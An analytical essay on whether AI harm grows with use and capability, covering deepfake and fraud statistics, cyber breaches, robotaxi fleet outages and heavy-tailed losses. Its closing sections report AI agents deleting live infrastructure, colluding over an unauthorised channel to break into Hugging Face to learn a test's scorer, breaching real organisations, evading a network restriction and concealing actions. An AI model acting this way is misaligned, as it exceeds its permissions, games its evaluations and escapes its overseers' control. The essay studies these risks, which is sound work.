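The pressure to fix failures is weakest where the person harmed isn't the customer. For example, a police department buys facial recognition software, and someone the software misidentifies might spend a night in jail. Unless that person learns that software was involved and can afford to sue, neither the police nor the vendor faces the consequences. There may also be no record of the error for engineers to learn from.

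People also fail to learn from errors they cannot see. A crash is obvious, but doctors who trust a sepsis tool may not realise when it has failed to warn them. Regulators also need somebody to hold responsible. Abraham and colleagues observe that regulators could stop driverless fleets because a few companies ran them under permits, while anonymous users have copied deepfake software thousands of times.

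Finally, the tasks given to a system can change. If a delivery robot becomes twice as reliable on pavements and its owner then sends it across busy roads, its experience on pavements is only partly relevant, and the harm rate may rise again. Past elasticities come from machines whose tasks changed slowly. A car did much the same job in 1972 as in 1921, but a chatbot that answered questions in 2023 may now spend a company's money.

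## Does harm from deliberate misuse scale differently from accidents?

Cars and airliners became safer because the people who ran them learned from experience how to prevent failures. A company whose driverless car hits somebody has the same reason to prevent another crash, but attackers learn from experience how to cause more harm. A fraudster who makes money from a fake video wants to do it again.

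Better AI also makes accidents less likely but misuse more effective. For example, it helps cars detect more cyclists, but it also makes fake videos more convincing. Booth similarly distinguishes incidents that stem from a system's limitations from those that technical advances make possible. He links the rise in deepfake incidents to rapid improvements in the quality and accessibility of deepfakes.

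### Why attackers might respond differently

For deliberate attacks, the three terms of harm become

harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Attackers choose the number of attempts with the other two terms in mind. If we ignore the risk of punishment and assume that the attacker gains whatever the victim loses, an attempt pays when

success rate × loss per success > cost per attempt

Suppose one fraudulent message in 10,000 succeeds and brings in $2,000, so the average message earns 20 cents. If each message costs 50 cents in labour, the fraud loses money and nobody attempts it. If AI cuts the cost to 5 cents, each message makes a profit of 15 cents, and the fraudster has a reason to contact everyone within reach. The tenfold fall in cost raises the number of attempts from zero to perhaps millions. A further tenfold fall might change little, because the fraudster is already contacting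 everyone.

Misuse could therefore grow in jumps and then level off, even if the cost of AI falls smoothly. Rich countries have a limited number of new targets. Mengesha and colleagues note that about 96% of US adults, or 249 million people, use the internet, a share that has been stable since 2023. Attackers can make more attempts mainly by contacting the same people more often, and many will grow warier.

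A falling success rate for fraud is also less reassuring than a falling crash rate. If fraudsters send ten times as many messages and the share that succeeds halves, there are five times as many victims. The extra messages benefit only the fraudsters, whereas extra miles in driverless cars also transport passengers. The success rate can also fall because the additional messages go to less promising targets, even if nobody has become better at spotting fraud.

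Defenders can act on each term:

- They can reduce attempts by making them more expensive or riskier. OpenAI and Google investigate suspected malicious use of their models and disrupt it, police arrest offenders, and social networks can reject fraudulent advertisements.
- They can lower the success rate by fixing vulnerable software, filtering messages and helping people recognise fakes. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs back Content Credentials, a system of watermarks and metadata that identifies AI-generated content. Booth notes that the popular image generator Midjourney does not support it.
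- They can limit the loss per success, for example when a bank delays an unusual transfer or a company restores its files from a backup.

If attempts grow fivefold, filters halve the success rate and banks cut the average loss per successful attempt by a fifth, harm still doubles (5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2). To keep harm from growing, defenders would have to cut the average loss per attempt by 80%, and do so again each time attempts grew fivefold.

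Defenders don't always have strong incentives to do this. Booth cites a Reuters report that Meta had projected that 10% of its revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". A platform that earns money from scam advertisements while others bear the losses resembles the nineteenth-century steamboat companies that left the cost of accidents to others.

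### A break in the deepfake record

Deepfakes offer one of the longest records of misuse. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. They wanted to know whether incidents had risen by more than the availability of the tools and public attention would predict, so they fitted the equation

ln(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × search interest + ln(exposure)

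where t is time and search interest is how often people looked up "deepfake" on Google. They then calculated the excess for each month:

excess = ln(actual incidents) − ln(expected incidents)

An algorithm for detecting sudden shifts found one in March 2022. Before then, the excess was mostly below its long-run average. Over the next 43 months it was 0.43 standard deviations above average, with hardly any slope. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake harm moved to a permanently higher level, whereas incidents with driverless cars rose after each major crash and then fell back.

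The flat level describes the excess, not the number of incidents. Dividing the same data more finely shows how much the two can differ.

| Period | Incidents per month | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017–June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020–September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021–December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023–January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February–September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

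In 2025 there were twice as many incidents per month as in the previous two years, yet the excess fell almost to its average. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to rapid growth in their exposure measure and leave open whether the risk really returned to normal. The equation also includes a time trend, which absorbs smooth growth before the excess is calculated. The trend's t² term is positive (p = 0.055), weak evidence that incidents were accelerating even relative to exposure. Deepfake harm could therefore still be growing even if the excess has levelled off.

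The exposure measure is weak. It counts stars on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. A star is a one-click bookmark for a project. Abraham and colleagues added up the stars of eight deepfake projects and halved each star's weight every 24 months, because tools become obsolete. But someone can star a project and never run it, or run it every day without starring it. The index also misses commercial products. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in December 2025. Those images would not change the index, because Grok isn't one of the eight projects.

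Abraham and colleagues link the break of March 2022 to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out after it. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, Roop's GitHub page dates from 28 May 2023, 14 months after the break, and FaceFusion's from 17 August 2023. An appendix to their own study describes Roop as the trigger of a viral surge in 2023. The two programs can't explain the break, though they may have contributed to the later rise in incidents.

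The date of the break is uncertain. When Abraham and colleagues varied how quickly the weight given to stars declined and reran the whole analysis, the main break fell in September 2021 or February 2022. The finer division puts a sharp rise in January 2023. At 0.7 incidents a month, the 15 months around March 2022 contain only about ten incidents, so a few news stories could move the break by several months. The large increase in deepfakes recorded in the database from 2023 onwards is much clearer.

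### Recalling a car and recalling a program

Abraham and colleagues attribute the different paths of driverless cars and deepfakes to who controls the technology. After the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Uber suspended its self-driving operations, federal investigators opened an inquiry, several states tightened their rules, and the industry cut back testing on public roads. Regulators knew which companies to contact, and those companies needed permits and had reputations to protect.

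Nobody could do the same for open-source deepfake tools. By May 2025, GitHub users had made 6,742 copies of the code for one such tool, Roop, and each copy can keep working even if the original disappears. No company can withdraw the program from all its users, and no regulator has authority over anonymous users around the world.

This explanation is plausible, but the study's statistical test of it is weak. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before and after each of 22 laws, company policies and international agreements. The excess fell sharply after TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020 and did not change significantly after the EU's AI Act took effect in 2024. They infer that measures work only when they reach a point of control, such as a platform. But the database recorded about one deepfake incident every three months in 2020, so the TikTok result depends on one or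 two cases. The same test suggests that a Facebook contest to improve deepfake detection made matters worse.

The Grok case is better evidence that control over a system matters. After the sexualised images spread, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. xAI limited its image tools to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. This was deliberate misuse, as with Roop, but one company ran the system and could change it for everybody. How quickly society can reduce a harm may depend more on whether somebody can switch the system off than on whether anyone intended the harm.

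### Investment fraud

Complaints to the police record victims' financial losses, unlike incident counts. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the US public and received 72,984 complaints about investment fraud in 2025 (IC3, 2026). Mengesha and colleagues compare the FBI's figures for the two most recent years.

| Investment fraud reported to the FBI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
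|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | about 48,000 | about 73,000 | 1.5 |
| Losses | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | 1.3 |
| Average loss per complaint | $137,000 | $119,000 | 0.87 |
| Complaints that mention AI | no figure | about 4,400 | unknown |

Investment fraud causes the largest losses of any online crime in the FBI's IC3 statistics, nearly three times as much as the next type. Total losses grew only because there were more victims, or more who complained, since the average loss fell by 13%. Some of the increase may come from people being more willing to report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives 859,532 complaints of all kinds in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, a rise of at least 16%. Even if that whole rise came from better reporting, and investment fraud shared in it equally, complaints about investment fraud would still have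 grown by about 30%.

The average loss varies greatly with the victim's age. Across all crimes in 2025, people aged 60 or over lost about $38,000 per complaint, while people in their twenties lost about $5,000. A fraudster who uses AI to find or persuade older victims could therefore cause much more harm without making more attempts or succeeding more often.

The FBI's 2025 report was the first to count complaints that mention AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives 22,364 such complaints across all crimes, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud. About 6% of investment-fraud complaints mentioned AI, and these made up 7% of investment-fraud losses.

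The true share could be far higher. Victims can report only what they noticed, and they are least likely to notice the most convincing fakes. If fakes improve, the share of complaints that mention AI could fall even as the use of AI rises. The FBI warns that its figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Mengesha and colleagues note that 85% of investment-fraud complaints in 2025, about 62,000, involved a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The number of complaints involving AI might therefore be anywhere from 4,400 to 62,000 or more.

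The growth rate is just as uncertain, because there is no comparable count for 2024. Complaints mentioning AI would have grown ninefold by 2025 if they had made up 1% of the 2024 total, but only 1.8-fold if they had made up 5%. Even a reliable count of frauds that involved AI wouldn't measure how much harm AI added, since some victims would have been defrauded anyway.

Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, that found only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. At that rate, the cryptocurrency frauds alone would have had about 1.24 million victims in 2025.

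Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify deepfake investment scams with the method they had applied to driverless cars and chatbots, but gave up. They believe that harm is rising. To judge whether it is rising faster than exposure, they would need the total number of fraudulent approaches, including those that people ignored, and nobody counts them. Cybersecurity organisations have reported a fourfold rise in detected deepfakes in one year and a 14-fold rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres in another, but these figures measure different things and also rise when detection improves.

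Whether scams are succeeding more often depends on the number of attempts, which is unknown. If attempts quadrupled while the number of victims grew by a factor of 1.5, the success rate fell by more than 60%. If attempts grew by only a fifth, it rose by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely that attempts are growing faster than harm, which would suggest that people are learning to recognise the scams. But the same pattern would appear if attempts had become cheaper and were aimed at less promising targets. The AI Incident Database doesn't settle the question either, because its matching entries for 2025 imply between 23 and 970,166 victims, depending on how one interprets reports that describe many cases at once.

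### Cyber capability and recorded breaches

For cyberattacks, one can compare the growth of AI capability with a long-running count of harm, though neither measure fits the question exactly. METR's time horizon mostly covers software engineering skills, which overlap with those attackers need. The time horizon has grown by a factor of at least 3.6 a year, and considerably faster since 2023.

The count of harm comes from Verizon, a US telecommunications company that collects case data from police, insurers and forensic firms for an annual report on data breaches. Mengesha and colleagues used the two latest reports, each covering November to October.

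| Confirmed data breaches in Verizon's reports | 2023–2024 | 2024–2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 12,195 | more than 22,000 | 1.8 |
| Finance and insurance | 927 | 1,300 | 1.4 |
| Finance and insurance, organisations known to have 1,000 or more employees | 117 | 50 | 0.4 |

Recorded breaches have grown faster than most crime, but more slowly than AI's ability to carry out long software tasks. If breaches in all sectors had grown 3.6-fold, Verizon would have recorded about 44,000. Unrecorded breaches could explain the whole difference only if the share of breaches that gets recorded had halved within a year.

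That is possible, because the organisations that contribute data change from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues think such changes and random noise probably explain the apparent fall at large financial organisations. Verizon didn't know the size of the organisation in 892 of the later period's 1,300 financial breaches. If 70 of those 892 were at large organisations, the later count would be 120 instead of 50, slightly above the 117 recorded a year earlier.

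The success rate of attacks is even harder to find. Among large financial organisations, breaches made up 87% of recorded security incidents in the earlier period and 96% in the later one. Attackers obviously don't succeed that often. Large banks investigate confirmed breaches thoroughly because they have to disclose them, but they probably deal with failed attacks internally, so those never reach Verizon. Since the recorded incidents are almost all successful attacks, they can't show whether defences are getting better or worse.

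Nobody records how many of these breaches involved AI, either. Mengesha and colleagues define an AI-enabled attack as one in which the attacker used AI for any purpose, and they assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the financial sector now qualify. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the category useless for measuring AI's contribution. An attack in which AI only corrected the grammar in an email counts as much as one that an AI system carried out almost alone. Anthropic disclosed the first documented large-scale attack carried out mostly by AI in November 2025.

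Mengesha and colleagues labelled cyberattacks on large financial organisations "unclassifiable" because the harm is uncertain and the number of attempts is unknown. Their method assumes that risk builds up through recorded use, such as the miles a car drives, but attackers don't publish records of their attempts.

The gap between capability and recorded breaches may exist because attackers do not yet use the best models, or because they use them mostly for work they could already do. Verizon judges that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up familiar techniques. Its evidence includes data from Anthropic on 793 users or groups who broke Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical user or group sought help with about 15 different techniques, so attackers were using AI widely even though it had not transformed what they could do.

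Defenders also use AI. Anthropic said in September 2025 that models had become useful in practice for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. If attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, capability can grow exponentially while the share of attacks that succeed stays level. Attackers may also face limits that AI doesn't remove, such as the difficulty of turning stolen data into money.

The gap is evidence that harm from misuse does not automatically grow as fast as capability, at least over one year, but it does not show that misuse is under control. If attackers are slow to adopt new tools, today's breaches reflect the models of a year or two ago, and harm may still catch up. If better defences explain the gap, it will last only as long as defenders keep pace. Financial regulators could help distinguish these cases because banks report breaches to them directly. Mengesha and colleagues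 think regulators may already hold enough data to classify the trend.

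## Do failures become larger or less isolated as systems become more capable?

Recorded data breaches have grown more slowly than AI's ability to carry out long software tasks, but counts of breaches, like counts of accidents, don't measure how much damage each one does. A more capable system could fail less often and still cause more total harm if each failure did more damage or spread further.

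In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) concludes that "risk of harm correlates only weakly with model capabilities". She drew on CSET's detailed review of more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways AI causes harm. Three are intentional: people design a system to do harm, misuse a harmless one, or attack one. The other three are unintentional: the system fails, its human supervisors fail, or a system that works as intended does damage because somebody used it in the wrong setting. When she sorted a random sample of 200 incidents, system failures contributed to 89, more than any other mechanism.

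Many of her examples involve simple software with a single purpose:

- An algorithm in Arkansas set the hours of home care for disabled people. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme.
- A voice-recognition program that was supposed to catch cheats in an English test marked 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas.
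- A gunshot detector sent Chicago police officers out about 70 times a day, which made them slower to reach people who had called for help.

Hoffmann infers that the context of a system's use, and how carefully people design, test and govern it, matter more than its power.

These cases show that weak systems can do great harm, but they can't establish that the correlation between capability and harm is weak. Hoffmann doesn't calculate a correlation, and in the body of the report she says only that a system's propensity to harm "is not always tied to its capabilities". Calculating one would also require data on uses that went well. Suppose 150 incidents involve simple systems and 50 involve advanced ones. If simple systems account for 95% of all use, the advanced ones cause about six times as many incidents per use. If each type accounts for half of all use, the simple ones cause three times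 as many.

Her finding also covers only harm up to 2025. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported how often two OpenAI models in a simulation carried out a cyberattack that nobody had asked for, against targets outside their task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off for Astra. Two models in one simulation are a small sample, but there is reason to expect such attacks to increase with capability, because a program has to be able to break into a computer before it can do so by mistake. Capability can therefore matter a great deal for break-ins by AI systems even if it matters little for most recorded harm.

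### When many copies share a fault

The Arkansas algorithm was not advanced, but its errors affected a large share of the people in the programme because the same software made all the calculations. How isolated a failure is depends partly on how many people rely on the same system.

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single fault that makes many systems fail at the same time. Suppose 100,000 delivery robots each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about 10 fail each day, and on most days the number is between 4 and 16. If they instead fail only because of a shared fault that occurs on one day in 10,000, the average is still 10 a day, but all 100,000 robots fail on the day the fault occurs and none fail on the other days.

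| Number of robots | Average failures per day | Worst day in 10,000, independent faults | Worst day in 10,000, shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | about 24 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 140 | 1,000,000 |

When the fleet grows tenfold, average harm grows tenfold whether faults are independent or shared. Harm on the worst day also grows tenfold with a shared fault, but only about sixfold with independent faults.

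A shared fault is also hard to detect in advance. Ten thousand days is 27 years, so an inspector who watches the fleet for five years has an 83% chance of recording no failures from it. The falling crash rates of driverless cars come from only a few years of data, so they provide little information about faults this rare.

San Francisco had a common-cause failure on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve robotaxis by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

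Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) traces the problem to a safety precaution. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that they backed up and cars had to wait.

A system that relies on remote staff can cope with growth for a long time and then fail abruptly. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 2. If requests triple to 6 a minute, hardly any car waits. If a blackout raises them to 15, the backlog grows by 5 a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last will wait half an hour. Waymo introduced its remote checks early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. City supervisors asked how many remote operators the company has for each car, but Waymo declined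 to say, so outsiders can't estimate how large an outage its staff could handle.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, a second thing the cars had in common, and warns that robotaxis could lose contact with their remote staff. A natural disaster could therefore freeze hundreds of them just when ambulances and evacuees need the roads.

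Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, stopped simultaneously in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Some were on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police suspected a system failure in the robotaxi service and said that nobody was injured (Caixin Global, 2026). The exact number of cars is uncertain. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 to a traffic police officer.

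Both failures were larger than earlier robotaxi failures could have been, because the fleets had grown. Neither required a more capable AI. A car stopped in a traffic lane hasn't crashed, so crashes per mile can keep falling while stoppages like these get larger.

A shared fault in moving cars would be worse. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes a fictional company that teaches its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a human face near the windscreen, and sends the update to every car. When several cities cover their buses with advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, the taxis brake sharply as they approach his printed face, causing thousands of collisions across the country. The scenario shows how a change that makes each car safer in tests could still lead to a common-cause failure.

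Another of their scenarios shows that a shared fault need not cause all its harm at once. Millions of people use a phone app to check their skin for cancer, but its developers trained it mainly on data from northern Europe, and it misses cancers on dark skin. Each missed cancer looks like an isolated error until researchers compare the figures a few years later and notice thousands of additional late diagnoses among Black patients.

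Splitting a fleet among several companies with different software would limit how many cars one fault can stop. But Williams and Yampolskiy describe a trade-off from normal accident theory, in which decentralising a system makes its parts less dependent on one another but the whole more complex, which creates new ways to fail. Central control also makes repairs quicker, as when Waymo updated its whole fleet in response to the blackout.

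### When a few events dominate the total

The largest failure can also be larger just because there are more failures. If someone buys ten times as many lottery tickets, their largest prize will probably be bigger even though the lottery hasn't changed. How much the largest failure grows depends on how quickly failures become rarer as their size increases.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large events make up much of the total. A common example is the power law, in which the chance that an event is at least as large as x is

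P(size ≥ x) = (s / x)^a

Here s is the smallest size to which the law applies, and a is the tail exponent. A lower a means that very large events are more common. Among n events, the expected number at least as large as x is n × (s / x)^a. Setting this to 1 gives the approximate size of the largest event:

largest event ≈ s × n^(1/a)

| Tail exponent a | Growth of the largest event when the number of events grows tenfold |
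|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.74 | 22-fold |
| 0.7 | 27-fold |

If a is below 1, the few largest events account for so much of the total harm that it also grows roughly as n^(1/a). Total harm then rises faster than the number of events, so the average harm per event increases as more events are counted.

Losses from data breaches appear to behave this way. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 events, mainly in the US, in which organisations lost control of people's personal data. For breaches affecting more than about 70,000 people, they estimated an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The largest breach, at the retailer TJX, probably exposed the data of more than 90 million people.

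The number of breaches grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of their sizes stayed the same. A typical breach was therefore no larger in 2008 than in 2000, even though the internet had changed greatly. Cumulative losses could still grow faster than the number of breaches, because each additional breach was another chance of an enormous one.

Harm from driverless cars and chatbots rose by only about 0.5% for each 1% increase in use, but that estimate counts harmful events and ignores their size. If the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7, total harm would rise by about 0.7% (0.5 / 0.7) for each 1% increase in use, which is still less than proportional, but closer to it. Ordinary car crashes don't follow such a power law, because only so many people can be in one crash, but failures caused by a fault shared across a whole fleet could.

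*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the most extreme data breaches had become more severe over time, but that cyber events as a whole had not. Among hacking breaches since 2014, two other distributions fitted the tail equally well: a power law with an upper limit, and the lognormal distribution, in which very large events eventually become much rarer than under a power law. The study estimates that the largest possible breach would expose tens of billions of identities. Some breaches have already exceeded one billion, so the largest breaches can't grow by many more factors of ten.

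Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to find claims with a common cause, such as the CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's update disabled computers at many organisations. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims each. They lacked reliable economic loss figures for most events, so they measured size by the number of victims. The tail exponent was 0.74, which makes an event ten times as large about 5.5 times rarer.

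They then estimated the average wait for events larger than any in their data. They measured size in multiples of the largest event in the data, a mass data theft through the file-transfer program MOVEit.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Average wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 206 years | 621 years |

An event 100 times as large would cost about $200 billion by their upper estimate. They find this reassuring because two natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than that and insurers survived.

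These figures are uncertain, as their standard deviations show, and a lognormal distribution fits the data about as well as a power law. The calculation also assumes that events remain as frequent as in 2020–2024. If the annual number of events grew by a factor of 1.5 each year for five years and the distribution of sizes stayed the same, there would be 7.6 times as many events a year, and the average wait for the $200 billion event would fall from 206 years to about 27.

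Henderson and colleagues compare their model's results with a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over about 30 years, and the match is imperfect. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the model predicts roughly one event of $10 billion or more in 28 years, but the list contains nine. However, 82% of the total losses on the list occurred from 1998 to 2004. Computers became much more powerful and more widely used after that, but the costliest catastrophes did not grow with them.

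This may be partly because people respond while a disaster is under way. During the NotPetya attack, companies that had heard about other victims switched off their computers before the malicious software could reach them. Henderson and colleagues think such reactions could make the largest events rarer than their power law predicts. A common-cause failure that takes only minutes, such as a faulty update to every car, would leave much less time to react.

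The yearly totals of the AI Incident Database don't account for severity, so they can't be used to estimate a tail exponent. The cyber results suggest what could happen if AI failures spread through shared software, but they don't provide an estimate for AI.

### Agents that disobey their users

AI agents are a newer source of failures whose size can vary enormously, because an agent can delete files, spend money or run other programs. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, tried to count cases in which AI systems acted against their users' intentions. Scheming, in the strict sense, is the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a system's developers or users. The study also counts related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. It proceeded in four steps:

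1. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. The posts mentioned AI together with scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of behaviour that was more likely to be related to scheming than to be an ordinary error.
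4. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 included duplicates. Merging these left 698 separate incidents.

Incidents grew much faster than the discussion around them.

| Measure | First month | Last month | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |

The first and last months began 120 days apart, so incidents doubled about every 52 days. METR's time horizon has doubled every 89 to 131 days in recent years. If the counts reflected real behaviour at a constant level of use, harm from agents would be growing faster than capability.

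But use was almost certainly not constant. Several popular agents came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on a user's computer. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, the rate per task did not change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no count of tasks, so they can't tell whether agents became more likely to misbehave.

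The comparison with other posts makes it unlikely that general excitement about AI explains the whole rise, but it doesn't rule out changes in who posts and what they post. X attracts many programmers, who were early users of agents and know how to document a fault. If they began to attach better screenshots, more posts would score 5 without any change in how agents behaved. The effect could be large because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so slightly stricter scoring would have excluded most of the 698.

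The scoring seems reasonably reliable. On a test set of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two experts slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other. Fake or misleading screenshots are a harder problem, since neither people nor models can always recognise them.

Most of the harm was minor or reversible, but there were exceptions:

- Claude Code, a programming agent, deleted the infrastructure behind a live service, including two and a half years of work that students had submitted.
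- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency token sent about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. The token's price fell by 60%.
- Kiro, an agent at Amazon's cloud business, decided to delete and rebuild a computing environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that incompetence could explain these cases just as well as scheming. An agent that misreads an instruction can delete a database without any hidden goal. Either way, the damage depends heavily on what people let the agent control. The same mistaken deletion might take a few minutes to fix in a test folder but destroy years of work in a live database. If companies give agents access to power grids or payment systems, failures will become larger even if agents behave as they do now.

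### Tests that reached real companies

Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that the harm AI does is limited to the power people put directly in its control. In 2026 some agents exceeded the power their developers had meant to give them.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to identify its own agents as the likely source.

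At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that since April three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

These disclosures concern break-ins, not injuries, and there are too few of them to establish a growth rate. Tests of cyber skills also ask agents to attack something, so an attack is more likely in these tests than in ordinary office work. The cases do show that a failure can spread from a test to companies that had no part in it.

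The Hugging Face case also shows that agents' failures can be far from independent. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, one or two would have joined. Since 700 took part, it seems that the agents influenced one another, shared a tendency to respond to the test in this way, or both. A company that runs ten times as many agents to get more work done may therefore also risk a failure ten times as large.

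### Do small failures warn of a catastrophe?

Yampolskiy's distinction between narrow and superintelligent AI suggests that they would fail for different reasons. If so, we can learn little about the chance of a catastrophe from small failures today. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the probability of a catastrophe were 25% every year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.75^10, or about 6%. Ten such years therefore can't rule out an annual risk of one in four at the 5% significance level.

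Small failures are better evidence about large ones if the same process produces both. Henderson and colleagues assume this about cyber losses, which lets them learn from more than 150 events instead of only the four largest. The assumption is reasonable when events differ mainly in size. For example, the same backlog of requests could stop 100 robotaxis or 10,000. The assumption is much less reasonable for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would involve abilities that today's systems don't have.

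Shaffer Shane and colleagues propose a middle position. They compare minor incidents with near misses in aviation, which reveal weaknesses before a plane crashes. A catastrophe would probably require several things to go wrong together, some of which can already happen separately. Suppose an agent causes a disaster only if it ignores an instruction, gets around a restriction, hides what it did and has access to something critical. If each has an independent 1 in 10 chance of occurring in a task, all four coincide in 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the chance of each of the first three rises to 1 in 2, the probability of disaster rises 125-fold, to 1 in 80. Minor incidents can reveal such a change even if none does serious damage.

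Warnings also lead people to add safeguards. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that after the stoppage in Wuhan, China suspended new licences for cars that drive without human supervision and told local governments to tighten safety reviews. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' cyber skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. If failures grow gradually, people have a chance to prepare after each one.

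This reply is convincing for failures that people notice, survive and can trace to somebody who can fix them. But safeguards tend to address the most recent failure. Waymo's update gives its cars more information about power cuts, whereas an earthquake might also damage roads and phone networks. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that after the outage, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

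The AI companies' record in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's tests had been breaching real organisations since April, but the company disclosed this only at the end of July. Another escape followed in September, after two months of warnings and after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. One of OpenAI's agents got around a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company quickly stopped that training run and paused other work with its most capable models.

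Long periods without failures bring a different danger. Williams and Yampolskiy describe disaster incubation theory, which holds that a good safety record makes organisations complacent. Staff gradually drop procedures that seem unnecessary, and nobody notices until an unusual situation requires those procedures. Safeguards can therefore weaken as well as accumulate, and they may be weakest after the longest period without failures.

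Deception would make periods with few reported failures even harder to interpret. People can see a robotaxi blocking a road, but an agent that conceals what it has done also hides the evidence that would warn them of a problem. If reports of disobedient agents fell next year, developers might have solved the problem or agents might have become better at hiding it, and a count of posts on X could not show which.
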